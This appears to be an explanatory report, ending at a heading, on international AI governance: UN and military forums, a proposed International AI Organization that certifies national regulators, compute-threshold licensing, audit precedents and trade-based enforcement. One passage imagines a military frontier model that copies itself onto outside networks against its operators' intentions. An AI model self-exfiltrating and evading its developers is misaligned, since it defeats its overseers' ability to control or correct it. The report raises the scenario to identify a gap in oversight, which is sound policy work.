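| Forum | Who takes part | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Non-military AI | None; reports on evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Non-military AI | None; discussion |
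| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | AI cooperation; military scope unclear | Founded by treaty; no known power to enforce rules |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | 128 treaty parties, with others attending | Lethal autonomous weapons | None yet; could lead to a binding agreement |
| REAIM summits | Invited states (not Russia), companies and researchers | Military AI | Voluntary |
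| Political Declaration | States that endorse it | Military AI | Voluntary; US work suspended |
| UN informal exchanges | UN members and non-governmental groups | Military AI | None; discussion |
| UNIDIR forum | Governments, industry and researchers | Military AI | None; discussion |

### Why the subjects are separate

Civilian and military AI have separate forums partly because of how international organisations divide their work. The General Assembly sends disarmament and international security to its First Committee, which handled the resolution on military AI. The Assembly adopted the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue without sending them to a main committee, under an agenda item on strengthening the UN system. Other organisations are limited by their founding documents. The Council of Europe's, for example, excludes national defence. Once different diplomats are working under each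 mandate, they have little reason to take on the other group's subject.

Governments also agree to civilian texts more readily. The General Assembly adopted the US-led resolution on non-military AI without a vote, but the United States and Russia voted against resolution 80/58. Just Security links this reluctance to armed forces' use of AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. States that see it working are wary of any rule that might stop them using it.

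The three largest military powers object to different things. The United States had argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN violates national sovereignty, and it did not attend the June exchanges. Russia attended and said it could accept talks if every decision required consensus and all the big powers took part. It proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, which US objections had kept from meeting formally that year. China voted for the resolution and supports a new UN process, but Just Security expects it to be cautious about near-term limits on its own forces.

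A consensus rule might bring Russia and eventually the United States into a new UN process, because each could block the result, but it could also prevent the process from reaching one.

Excluding military uses once helped secure American consent on civilian AI. It no longer does so reliably, because the United States has since rejected any UN role in AI governance. That objection is about sovereignty, which a military exemption does not address. This seriously weakens the argument that governments should start with civilian AI because it is easier. Civilian talks have been easier to convene than military ones, but the state with the most influence over frontier developers now objects to the UN handling either subject.

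Secrecy is the most practical reason for separation. A panel of independent scientists that reviews existing research can use company reports, academic papers and published tests, but it could not use classified evaluations of a military model. Governments would be unlikely to give this material to 40 outside experts, and a report that left it out might give a misleading picture of military AI. The panel might therefore learn little about state projects even if the General Assembly removed the non-military limit.

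Human rights groups think the separation has gone too far. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) criticises the habit of treating armed forces as a special case. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that human rights law is binding in peace and in war and applies to AI from development onwards. The two criticisms are not independent, since Siatitsa and Falchetta both work for Privacy International.

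Holding a separate meeting on military AI does not release any government from its human rights obligations. But diplomats in the military forums may concentrate on the law of armed conflict and overlook how armies use AI in peacetime, for example to watch people or select recruits.

In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson worries more broadly that military AI which can propose or carry out strikes within seconds is testing whether international cooperation remains credible at all. Just Security makes the more practical complaint that the talks overlap and that states of all sizes already struggle to participate properly in so many UN working groups.

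### What neither side covers

Intelligence work fits neither set of forums well. The UN texts divide AI into military and non-military, with no separate category for national security like the one in the Council of Europe convention. Read literally, "non-military" includes a civilian spy agency's use of AI to search intercepted messages. Governments seem very unlikely to accept that reading and discuss such an agency's systems at the Global Dialogue. The military forums touch on intelligence when it serves armed forces, and Geiss mentioned early warning and reconnaissance as areas where AI is spreading. But domestic surveillance and covert influence operations by a civilian agency have no obvious place on those forums' agendas.

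General-purpose models pose a different problem because they could fall under either the civilian or the military forums. The scientific panel can study a commercial model's capabilities, and the military forums can discuss how a commander should use a product built on it. Neither can require the developer to test the model before selling it to civilian and military customers, and participants in each can reasonably regard the other as the better place to discuss the model's training.

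In practice, discussions of civilian and military AI already overlap. At the June exchanges on military AI, China accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, which is a complaint about civilian regulation. UNIDIR's guidelines for industry may do more to connect the two subjects. Geiss argues that decisions companies make during design and development determine whether military systems are reliable and can operate lawfully. UNIDIR is consulting software developers, subcontractors and investors as well as arms firms, so it may reach companies whose main business is civilian. However, the guidelines will be voluntary, so companies can ignore them.

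The most serious omission is loss of control inside a state project. Suppose a defence ministry trains a frontier model in its own computing centre, and during testing the model copies itself onto outside networks against its operators' intentions. The project lies outside the scientific panel's mandate. It also falls largely outside the work of the expert group on autonomous weapons, because the model is not a weapon that selects targets. The Political Declaration's standard is accountable use within a chain of command, but the ministry has not yet used the model in any operation.

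UNIDIR comes closest to addressing such a case. Geiss said in October that it is hard to judge how near machines are to acting outside human control, and that UNIDIR wants to resolve this uncertainty. But much of the concern in military forums is about a gradual loss of human judgement as officers rely on software to interpret warnings or choose targets. A model that evades its own developers is a separate danger and could cause harm long before any officer used it. UNIDIR also has no right to information from a secret laboratory.

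Other governments would need to hear of such an accident quickly, since the model could already be running on their networks. An AI safety alert system proposed in September 2026 would connect only the United States and China. The confidence-building measures that some states suggested in Geneva could include a promise by more countries to warn others when a military system escapes control. But according to Just Security, the current US administration would almost certainly not take part in any UN process on military AI.

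## Standards for developers and certification of states

None of the existing forums can require developers to test a model before releasing it. Trager and colleagues would have national governments impose that requirement, since they can already inspect and fine companies on their territory. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would agree on standards with those governments and audit how well each one enforces them.

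### From an agreed standard to a certificate

The process would have five steps:

1. The IAIO agrees minimum safety standards with national regulators, taking technical advice from companies and academics.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law.
3. The state's regulator licenses AI firms and data centres, monitors them and penalises those that break the rules.
4. The IAIO audits the state, checking both its laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them.
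5. The IAIO grants or withholds a certificate. Members would limit their AI trade to certified states, so losing the certificate would be costly.

A company that wanted to train a large model in France, for example, would apply to a French regulator and might never deal with the IAIO. If the regulator approved a dangerous project, the IAIO could not stop the training run or fine the company. It could only find that French oversight fell short and, if France did nothing about it, withdraw the country's certificate.

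Forestry has a similar two-layer system. More than forty organisations check companies against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, which promotes sustainably harvested wood, and a single accreditation body checks those organisations. For AI, national regulators would check companies, and the IAIO would check the regulators.

Trager and colleagues give several reasons for certifying states and leaving firms to national regulators. Safety inspectors may need to see how a company trains its models, and leading states are unlikely to show that to an international body. National regulators can also respond to violations more quickly. Governments can accept the scheme more easily because they keep some freedom over how they write the rules. Each government also acts under its own laws, so no treaty has to give the IAIO power over companies.

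Many governments have no regulator capable of monitoring AI firms. The IAIO could offer to do it for them, while the home state kept the power to punish violations. A small country would save the cost of building its own agency and keeping it up to date. International monitoring might also earn more trust than a country's own. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared its inspections with a lift company's, which are more convincing than a sign saying that "the owner of the house has inspected it".

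Demand for this service could be high. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the rules on general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings. None of these jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, so an audit today would mostly examine powers that regulators had never used. The audits would matter more where foreign companies rented local data centres.

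The EU comes closest to what the IAIO would require. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and an IAIO auditor would have to decide whether that was enough. The United States would be a harder case because its main laws on frontier developers come from states such as California and New York, and the auditor would have to decide whether a few state laws amount to national oversight.

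### Three licences

Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO should require each state to license models, firms and data centres.

A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Before training, the developer would give the regulator details of its methods, data and hardware, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The regulator would have the technical means to check that the model was trained on the declared hardware. It would also control access to the finished model and require security against copying and forbidden kinds of fine-tuning.

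A firm would need its own licence once it used more than a certain amount of compute to train models. Trager and colleagues give no figure for this limit. The regulator would consider the firm's security, how it shares its models and whether it has followed the rules in the past.

Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised AI chips would need a licence too. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought, protect customers' models from hackers, and report anyone who trained a frontier model or used one for high-risk purposes. They would also have to turn away unlicensed firms and projects, so a developer that avoided the regulator would struggle to find anywhere to train its models.

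Trager and colleagues want new liability laws alongside the licences. They note that in the United States, people harmed by AI may struggle even to establish the right to sue under existing law.

The limits for models and data centres fit together. A leading chip of 2023, such as Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. A centre with 1,000 chips then performs:

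1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the monthly total is:

4 × 10^17 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The smallest data centre that needs a licence could, in about a month, train the smallest model that needs one.

A smaller centre could do the same work more slowly, taking two months with 500 chips or about ten months with 100. A developer could also split a training run among several centres, each below the limit. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators look at how close together and how well connected the centres are, and use operators' reports to spot divided runs. But operators below the limit would not have to report. Trager and colleagues add that it may be better to measure a data centre by its total computing speed, since a limit of 1,000 chips allows more computing power as chips get faster.

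### The thresholds three years later

These numbers were only examples, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the compute limit over time. Training GPT-4, the leading model when they wrote, took about 20 times the suggested limit. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Some developers have probably exceeded that since, because the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

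Data centres have outgrown the proposal even more. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it worked on a single model at 40 per cent of full speed, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than half an hour.

Nobody has published an exact count of the models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might have been. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 above 10^23. The number above 10^24 was therefore at least 33 and possibly a few hundred, and it has grown since. These counts leave out models that developers have kept secret. Anyone can download some of the counted models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), and a new licensing rule could not recall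 the copies that people already have.

Regulators have mostly chosen higher thresholds. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate other models (European Commission, 2025). California and New York use 10^26 FLOP. The table compares these thresholds, using the same assumptions about chips as before. Its forecast for 2027 is from Epoch AI, and its forecast for 2028 is from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

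| Training compute | Who uses the threshold | Time needed with 1,000 chips | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Suggested for the IAIO in 2023 | 1 month | At least 33 by mid-2025, possibly a few hundred |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | 9 to 10 months | 33 by mid-2025; a forecast of 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York | 8 years | 2 in April 2025; a forecast of about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 |

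The forecasts are uncertain. Epoch AI forecasts 30, but the number could be anywhere from 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many companies stay near the frontier.

New York classifies frontier AI developers by both compute and revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must produce a transparency report, and those with annual revenue of at least $500 million form a separate class of large developers. The original version of the law used spending on compute instead of revenue, and also covered models made by distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped both provisions in favour of California's approach. Revenue is easy to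 check and the test spares small firms, but a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could count as small. Without the distillation rule, a company could also copy many of a frontier model's abilities into a smaller model that the law doesn't cover.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

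Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger regulators have in mind. If they fear unknown abilities in the newest models, it should rise with the frontier so that they can concentrate on those models. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. The same regulator may well fear both. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10^24 FLOP as the most cautious choice but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens. It recommends using compute mainly as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold fits that advice, and an IAIO standard would need a similar provision.

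A licensing requirement would go further than the laws in the EU, California and New York. Those laws require developers to document their models and manage the risks, but not to get permission before training.

### Audits in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues base the IAIO on three existing audit systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) examines each state's aviation laws, licensing and handling of safety problems, and publishes how well the state complies. If the auditors doubt that a government can properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can declare a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO also helps governments fix problems. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, it sent its own staff and experts from four countries to provide training there, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern.

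The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, audits whether states follow its safety rules. It has no power to punish them, but other countries use its findings when deciding whether to inspect, detain or refuse ships.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, separately assesses whether a country has adopted its 40 recommendations and whether the country's system achieves 11 practical outcomes. The second assessment would be especially useful for AI, because a government could pass every law the IAIO asked for and still leave its regulator without engineers. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They acknowledge that money laundering is hard to measure, so greater compliance does not prove that there is less of it.

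The paper cites aviation's safety record as evidence of results. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, which the paper gives as the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying has become much safer, but these figures do little to show how much ICAO contributed.

The starting year of 1944 is a poor choice. Much of the world was at war, and governments signed the convention creating ICAO only that December. The permanent organisation began work in 1947, and its regular audits of all member states began in 1999. Those audits are the part that the IAIO would copy, and they cannot explain any of the improvement before 1999.

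The figure for 2019 depends on the definition of an accident. *2019 still one of aviation's safest years despite 737 MAX* (Creedy, 2020) reports that the Aviation Safety Network, the database that Trager and colleagues cite, counted 20 fatal accidents that year and only 10 in 2017. Ending the comparison in 2017 would therefore have made the improvement look much larger. *Global airline safety record improved in 2019* (Business Travel News Europe, 2020) reports that the airlines' own association counted 53 accidents in 2019, eight of them fatal.

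Accident rates are a better measure because they account for growth in traffic. ICAO's *Aviation safety improved despite the challenges of pandemic recovery* (2024) gives 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023, down from 2.05 the year before. Deaths per billion passengers fell from 50 to 17 over the same period, though a single crash can sharply change the death rate. 2025 had fewer accidents than 2024 but more deaths, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

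Even with perfect accident data over time, researchers could not separate the effect of ICAO's work from that of jet engines, radar and better pilot training, which also made flying safer. Trager and colleagues themselves write that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports. To isolate the effect of ICAO's audits, researchers would have to compare countries before and after an audit, or compare countries that acted on the findings with countries that didn't.

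Aviation is better evidence that such a system is feasible than that it would work for AI. Governments that agree on little else have let outsiders audit their aviation regulators for more than two decades. It is much harder to judge whether AI audits would prevent disasters, and the IAIO might not find out for a long time. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a weakness in oversight eventually shows up in the statistics. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, so a decade without one would not show that the audits were working.

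### Votes and board seats

Trager and colleagues consider three legal forms for the IAIO: a UN agency, an independent non-profit body, or a partnership between governments and private organisations. Their outline uses the non-profit form. They point to ICANN, the private organisation that manages the internet's domain names, which works effectively but attracts complaints that no legitimate authority oversees it. A private body can start work sooner, but one that governments create together has a better claim to speak for them.

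It would be harder to agree on who controls the board. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, which makes the IAEA easier to run. Their interests in AI regulation differ more, and some might use the IAIO to learn about the capabilities of rivals' firms.

Powerful states may refuse to join unless they have extra influence. The options include votes weighted by the size of each economy, permanent board seats, and decisions by consensus, which in practice also favours the powerful. Trager and colleagues see promise in the IAEA's method of reserving board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, whichever they are at the time. This would give odd results in AI, because the United States and China build most of the leading models, and most of the other reserved seats would go to countries whose developers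 are well behind.

Extra influence would also let leading states weaken standards that their own firms disliked. The Forest Stewardship Council guards against a similar danger by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so companies cannot outvote everyone else. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board to include technical experts, civil society, and states both with and without frontier developers. If such a board voted to withhold a certificate from the United States or China, that government might leave rather than accept the result.

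A smaller group of countries could begin without them, a fallback that Trager and colleagues also suggest. In October 2026, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU supported a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, to create an international monitor for AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation, so such a body might have to start without the country where many of the leading developers are based.

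### Keeping trade secrets

Leading states also worry that an international regulator would help others copy their firms' technology. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that less advanced countries used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. IAIO staff might pass on anything they learn about a company's algorithms, data or training settings, and hackers might steal the organisation's records.

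The main protection is to have each country's regulators inspect its own firms. Trager and colleagues call these regulators a "firewall". American officials, for example, would inspect American firms, and the International AI Organization (IAIO) would assess how well the officials did their work.

This protection would be weaker in countries that used the IAIO's monitoring service. For example, a small state might host a large data centre where a foreign company trained its best models. International inspectors there would be close to the information that the company's home government wanted to protect.

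Requests to change a standard can also reveal secrets. Suppose an American company discovers an algorithm that cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability to a tenth. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would then be as capable as one that used to take 10^24, so the licensing threshold should fall tenfold. But if the US government asked for that change, other countries would learn that the algorithm existed and roughly how much compute it saved. Regulators could estimate such savings without seeing the algorithm, by comparing the compute used for different models with their test scores, but they would still have to decide when to tell the IAIO.

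The IAEA faced a similar problem after the Gulf War of 1991, when secret nuclear sites in Iraq came to light and the agency began to consider intelligence from member states. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign non-disclosure agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general in private. The IAIO could adopt the same precautions. It could also accept a standard that a state recommended without explaining the technical reasons, but other members might then suspect that the state had chosen the standard to suit its own companies.

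Many useful standards involve few secrets. Regulators can test a model for bias, or find out whether it will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack, without knowing how the developer trained it. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to make progress on standards like these. They think leading states will sometimes withhold information relevant to other standards, even when sharing it would make the public safer.

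### States that vouch for their own firms

The arrangement that protects trade secrets also makes it easier for a government to cover up for its companies. The United States and China would each inspect firms that their economies and armed forces depend on, and then assure the IAIO that those firms comply. Blix's remark about the owner of the house applies most strongly to these two governments. Yet they are the least likely to use the IAIO's monitoring service, which Trager and colleagues designed mainly for states without large regulators.

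Certification of states can fail even when governments are honest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. The FAA was one of the most respected aviation regulators in the world, and an audit of its general procedures would probably not have found the fault in one aircraft's software.

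European regulators carried out their own review before they let the 737 MAX fly again. Trager and colleagues would similarly let leading states assess one another's oversight of AI alongside the IAIO, as the FAA already assesses other countries' oversight of aviation. Such checks would make it harder for a government to protect a favoured company. But the risk of exposing secrets would be greatest if American inspectors had to enter Chinese laboratories, or Chinese inspectors American ones.

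The IAIO could check some of a national regulator's findings itself by testing models that are already on sale. It could buy access like any other customer, test whether a model refused dangerous requests, and compare the results with the regulator's reports. If the two often disagreed, the IAIO would have grounds to question the regulator's certificate without having seen any company's secrets. For models that a company used only inside its own laboratories, the IAIO would have to rely on what the home government reported.

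## Enforcement through access to markets

Losing an IAIO certificate would hurt a state only if other governments restricted AI trade with it. Trager and colleagues call this arrangement conditional market access. Each government would write the restrictions into its own law, so the IAIO would need no enforcement powers.

### Refusing imports and exports

On the import side, members would ban the sale of AI products unless every state in the supply chain held a certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that any AI used in developing a product should come from a certified state, so the ban would apply to much more than chatbots. An uncertified state's AI companies would lose customers in every member state, and manufacturers elsewhere would have a reason to stop using their models.

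Members would refuse to export AI chips, models and products to uncertified states. Governments already run four joint export control groups, for missile, nuclear, chemical and biological, and conventional military technology. Their members exchange information about sensitive sales and have a "no undercut" policy, under which one member should not sell a buyer the same goods that another has refused to sell it. These groups also have experience with general-purpose goods, since many of the chemicals and laboratory machines on their lists have ordinary uses.

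Trager and colleagues expect that a state would need a certificate to buy chips but that a certificate would not guarantee a sale, because governments restrict chip exports for other reasons too. This weakens the incentive to get certified for some of the states that matter most. If China expects the United States to refuse it the best chips whether or not it is certified, the certificate requirement gives it no reason to seek certification.

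### Enforcement as the default

Governments often fail to punish a state that breaks a treaty. Each would lose trade or goodwill by punishing it, while all would share the benefit, so each would rather leave it to the others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that, after a transition period, a state could keep its own certificate only if its law restricted AI trade with uncertified states. If France kept buying from an uncertified supplier, French companies could lose access to every other member's market.

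Enforcement would then continue unless members agreed to stop it. A government that wanted to spare an ally would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked for parts of maritime regulation. They accept that this stronger version would take more political will to launch, and that the exit of a few large markets could lead others to leave in turn.

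### When compliance pays

A simple example shows how large the certified market has to be. Suppose a state earns $10 billion a year from AI exports, and compliance with the IAIO's standards would cost it $1.5 billion a year. If it breaks the standards, there is a 50 per cent chance that members find out and exclude it. Let *s* be the share of its exports that goes to certified markets. The expected cost of a violation is:

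0.5 × *s* × $10 billion = *s* × $5 billion

Compliance pays when this is more than $1.5 billion, which happens when the state sells more than 30 per cent of its AI exports (*s* > 0.3), or more than $3 billion worth, to certified markets.

Now suppose the state's AI industry still earns $10 billion but makes $8 billion of it at home. Exclusion would put only the remaining $2 billion at risk. Even if every export went to a certified market, the expected loss would be $1 billion, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the import ban alone could never make compliance worthwhile for this state.

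A chip ban might persuade the state to comply, because it affects sales in the home market. If a lack of chips would cost the state's companies $4 billion a year in domestic sales, the expected loss rises to $3 billion and compliance pays again. The ban works only if the state cannot make enough good chips itself.

| State | Revenue at risk | Chance of exclusion | Expected loss | Is compliance worth $1.5 billion? |
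|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter with 30 per cent of sales in certified markets | $3 billion | 50% | $1.5 billion | Break-even |
| Exporter with all its sales in certified markets | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion | Yes |
| The same exporter, rarely caught | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | No |
| Large home market, import ban only | $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion | No |
| Large home market, import and chip bans | $6 billion | 50% | $3 billion | Yes |

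The example overstates the regime's strength by treating all lost revenue as a loss. Excluded companies would save some costs and find some other customers. If each lost dollar of sales cost the exporter 30 cents, compliance would break even only if all exports went to certified markets. An exclusion lasting several years, however, would cost more than the example allows. A powerful state would probably be less likely to be excluded, since other governments depend on its market.

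The 30 per cent figure also assumes that a certified state may keep selling AI to uncertified ones. Under the stronger version, it would have to give up those sales. If a violator could keep all its customers until it was caught, complying would be worthwhile only if certified markets took about 77 per cent of exports. The stronger version therefore needs many large markets to take part from the start.

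The stronger version is also easier to unravel. Suppose the exporter sells everything to members, and one large market leaves. If the exporter stays, it must stop selling to that market and still pay $1.5 billion for compliance. If it leaves too, it avoids the compliance cost but loses its sales to the remaining members. The exporter does better by leaving once the departing market takes more than 42.5 per cent of its exports. Each departure also shrinks the market that the remaining members would lose by leaving. Under the weaker version, the exporter could stay certified and sell to both sides, so it would leave only if the remaining members bought less than $1.5 billion worth of its exports.

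The trade penalties work least well on the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, because both have large home markets for AI and could draw other states out of the agreement with them. The penalties would work better on smaller states that export AI services or want to host data centres. This calculation leaves out any reasons other than trade that governments may have to comply.

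### Evidence from treaties, aviation and shipping

Trager and colleagues support their use of trade with a large review of research on treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. It made exceptions to the conclusion in its title for trade and finance treaties and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms.

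Trager and colleagues infer from this that agreements with a trade component are more likely to work, but that goes further than the finding. Trade treaties are usually between governments that want to trade, whereas the IAIO would use trade to enforce safety rules that some governments might not want. The result on enforcement is more relevant. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement could make treaties in other fields more effective. But governments may accept strict enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

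Aviation offers a closer comparison, because the FAA, the US aviation regulator, rates foreign governments rather than individual airlines. It puts a country in Category 1 if the country's regulator meets international standards and in Category 2 if not. In a 2022 Federal Register notice, the FAA reported that two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, but that 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1 by then. The FAA called this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness".

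The improvement is large, but the FAA had no comparison group of countries free from the threat of restrictions, and international audits and technical help also improved over the same years. The two figures also cover different sets of countries. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list if they have no flights to the United States, no ticket-sharing with US airlines and little contact with the FAA, so some weak regulators may have left the count without improving.

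The penalty is also milder than a ban. When the FAA put Mexico in Category 2, it let Mexican airlines keep their existing US flights but barred new routes, and it stopped US airlines from selling tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021)). Mexico regained its rating after more than two years, during which the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)). It is unclear from this case how much the penalty contributed to the recovery compared with the help.

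An FAA downgrade can matter even when it affects few flights. Thailand's flag carrier had already closed its Los Angeles route when the FAA downgraded the country, but Aviation Week's *USA downgrades Thailand’s aviation safety to Category 2* warned that other governments might add their own restrictions, since many treat the FAA's rating as a global standard. An IAIO certificate could similarly influence governments outside the regime.

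Shipping has better data on the effects of inspections. Port officials can inspect a foreign ship and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examines Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, officials reported 63 per cent fewer deficiencies than in the previous inspection. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a ship that inspectors catch in an unusually bad state will tend to look better next time.

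The evidence that fewer faults lead to fewer accidents is mixed. *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections with six years of accident records. Inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of very serious accidents, but not of less serious ones. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the worst accidents are the main concern. But port officials examined the ships, whereas IAIO auditors would mostly examine governments.

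Ship detentions also rise when business is good. *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance* (Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos, 2026) compared monthly detention rates in two large port inspection regimes with freight prices from 2010 to 2021. Owners may postpone repairs or keep old ships in service when voyages are especially profitable. The data are monthly totals, so they cannot show what any owner decided. If AI companies behave the same way, a penalty that deters them in an ordinary year may fail during a boom.

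### Evidence from money-laundering lists

The FATF publishes two lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix their problems, and the blacklist names those that are not cooperating. Grey-listing imposes no formal penalty, but banks and investors may avoid a listed country because dealing with it means more checks and more legal risk. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) calls this market enforcement.

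Researchers disagree about how much money a listed country loses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, based on data from 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which economic factors to control for. Several earlier studies they review found small effects or none.

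Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller loss, of 1.3–2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden change on the date the FATF published each list, to separate the effect of listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. Inflows dropped by 1.2–1.4 percentage points on that date. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list.

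These studies measure money rather than crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results do not show a reduction in money laundering. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. This fits the example of the state with a large home market, and it suggests that the same pressure may not work well on the United States or China.

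Grey listing leads governments to pass laws. The U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) credits it with driving reforms, as governments carry out the action plans they have agreed to. The share of compliant countries rose from 36 to 76 per cent between 2012 and 2022, but compliance here means only that a country had adopted suitable laws and regulations.

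The results in practice were much worse. The FATF had evaluated 120 of 205 jurisdictions, and 97 per cent of those had low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering (FATF 2022). Only 10 per cent supervised those businesses effectively. Part of the gap between laws and results comes from timing, because the FATF updated its scores for laws after follow-up reviews but not its scores for effectiveness. Even so, governments under trade pressure seem to find it much easier to pass laws than to make them effective.

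### Tracing AI in products and services

Customs officers can inspect a ship or a crate of chips, but they cannot see which AI model helped to design a car. A manufacturer might use one model to write its software, another to test parts and a third to answer customers, and none of them would necessarily leave a trace in the finished product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to the records that the Forest Stewardship Council uses to track wood from forest to shop, and to new technical standards for marking the origin of digital files.

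Records of that kind depend on honest declarations. An importer could declare which models were used to make a product and face penalties for lying, but a regulator would need access to the manufacturer's computers to check. The rule would be easier to apply to companies that sell a model directly or build a product around one. If it applied to every product made with any help from AI, it would probably cover most of world trade.

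Online services are easier to find but harder to stop. A regulator can order app stores, cloud companies and payment firms to drop a service that comes from an uncertified state. Large businesses would mostly obey, but individuals could still reach the service through a foreign connection. A supplier could also set up a subsidiary in a certified state and sell the same model from there. The import rule would therefore have to depend on where a company trained its model, regardless of where the seller is based.

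Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case. Many of their users never pay the developer, so a developer in an uncertified state would lose fewer sales by being excluded. A member could forbid its companies to use such a model, but a company might modify the model and present the result as its own. Members could also require their own developers to keep powerful models closed, but that would not restrict models from elsewhere.

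*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that manufacturers build controls into AI chips in return for access to more markets. The controls would constrain anyone who used the chips, including hostile users. According to the paper, the main obstacle is adoption rather than technical feasibility. Chips already in use would lack the controls, and buyers would have a reason to prefer suppliers that left them out.

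### Chip controls, smuggling and distillation

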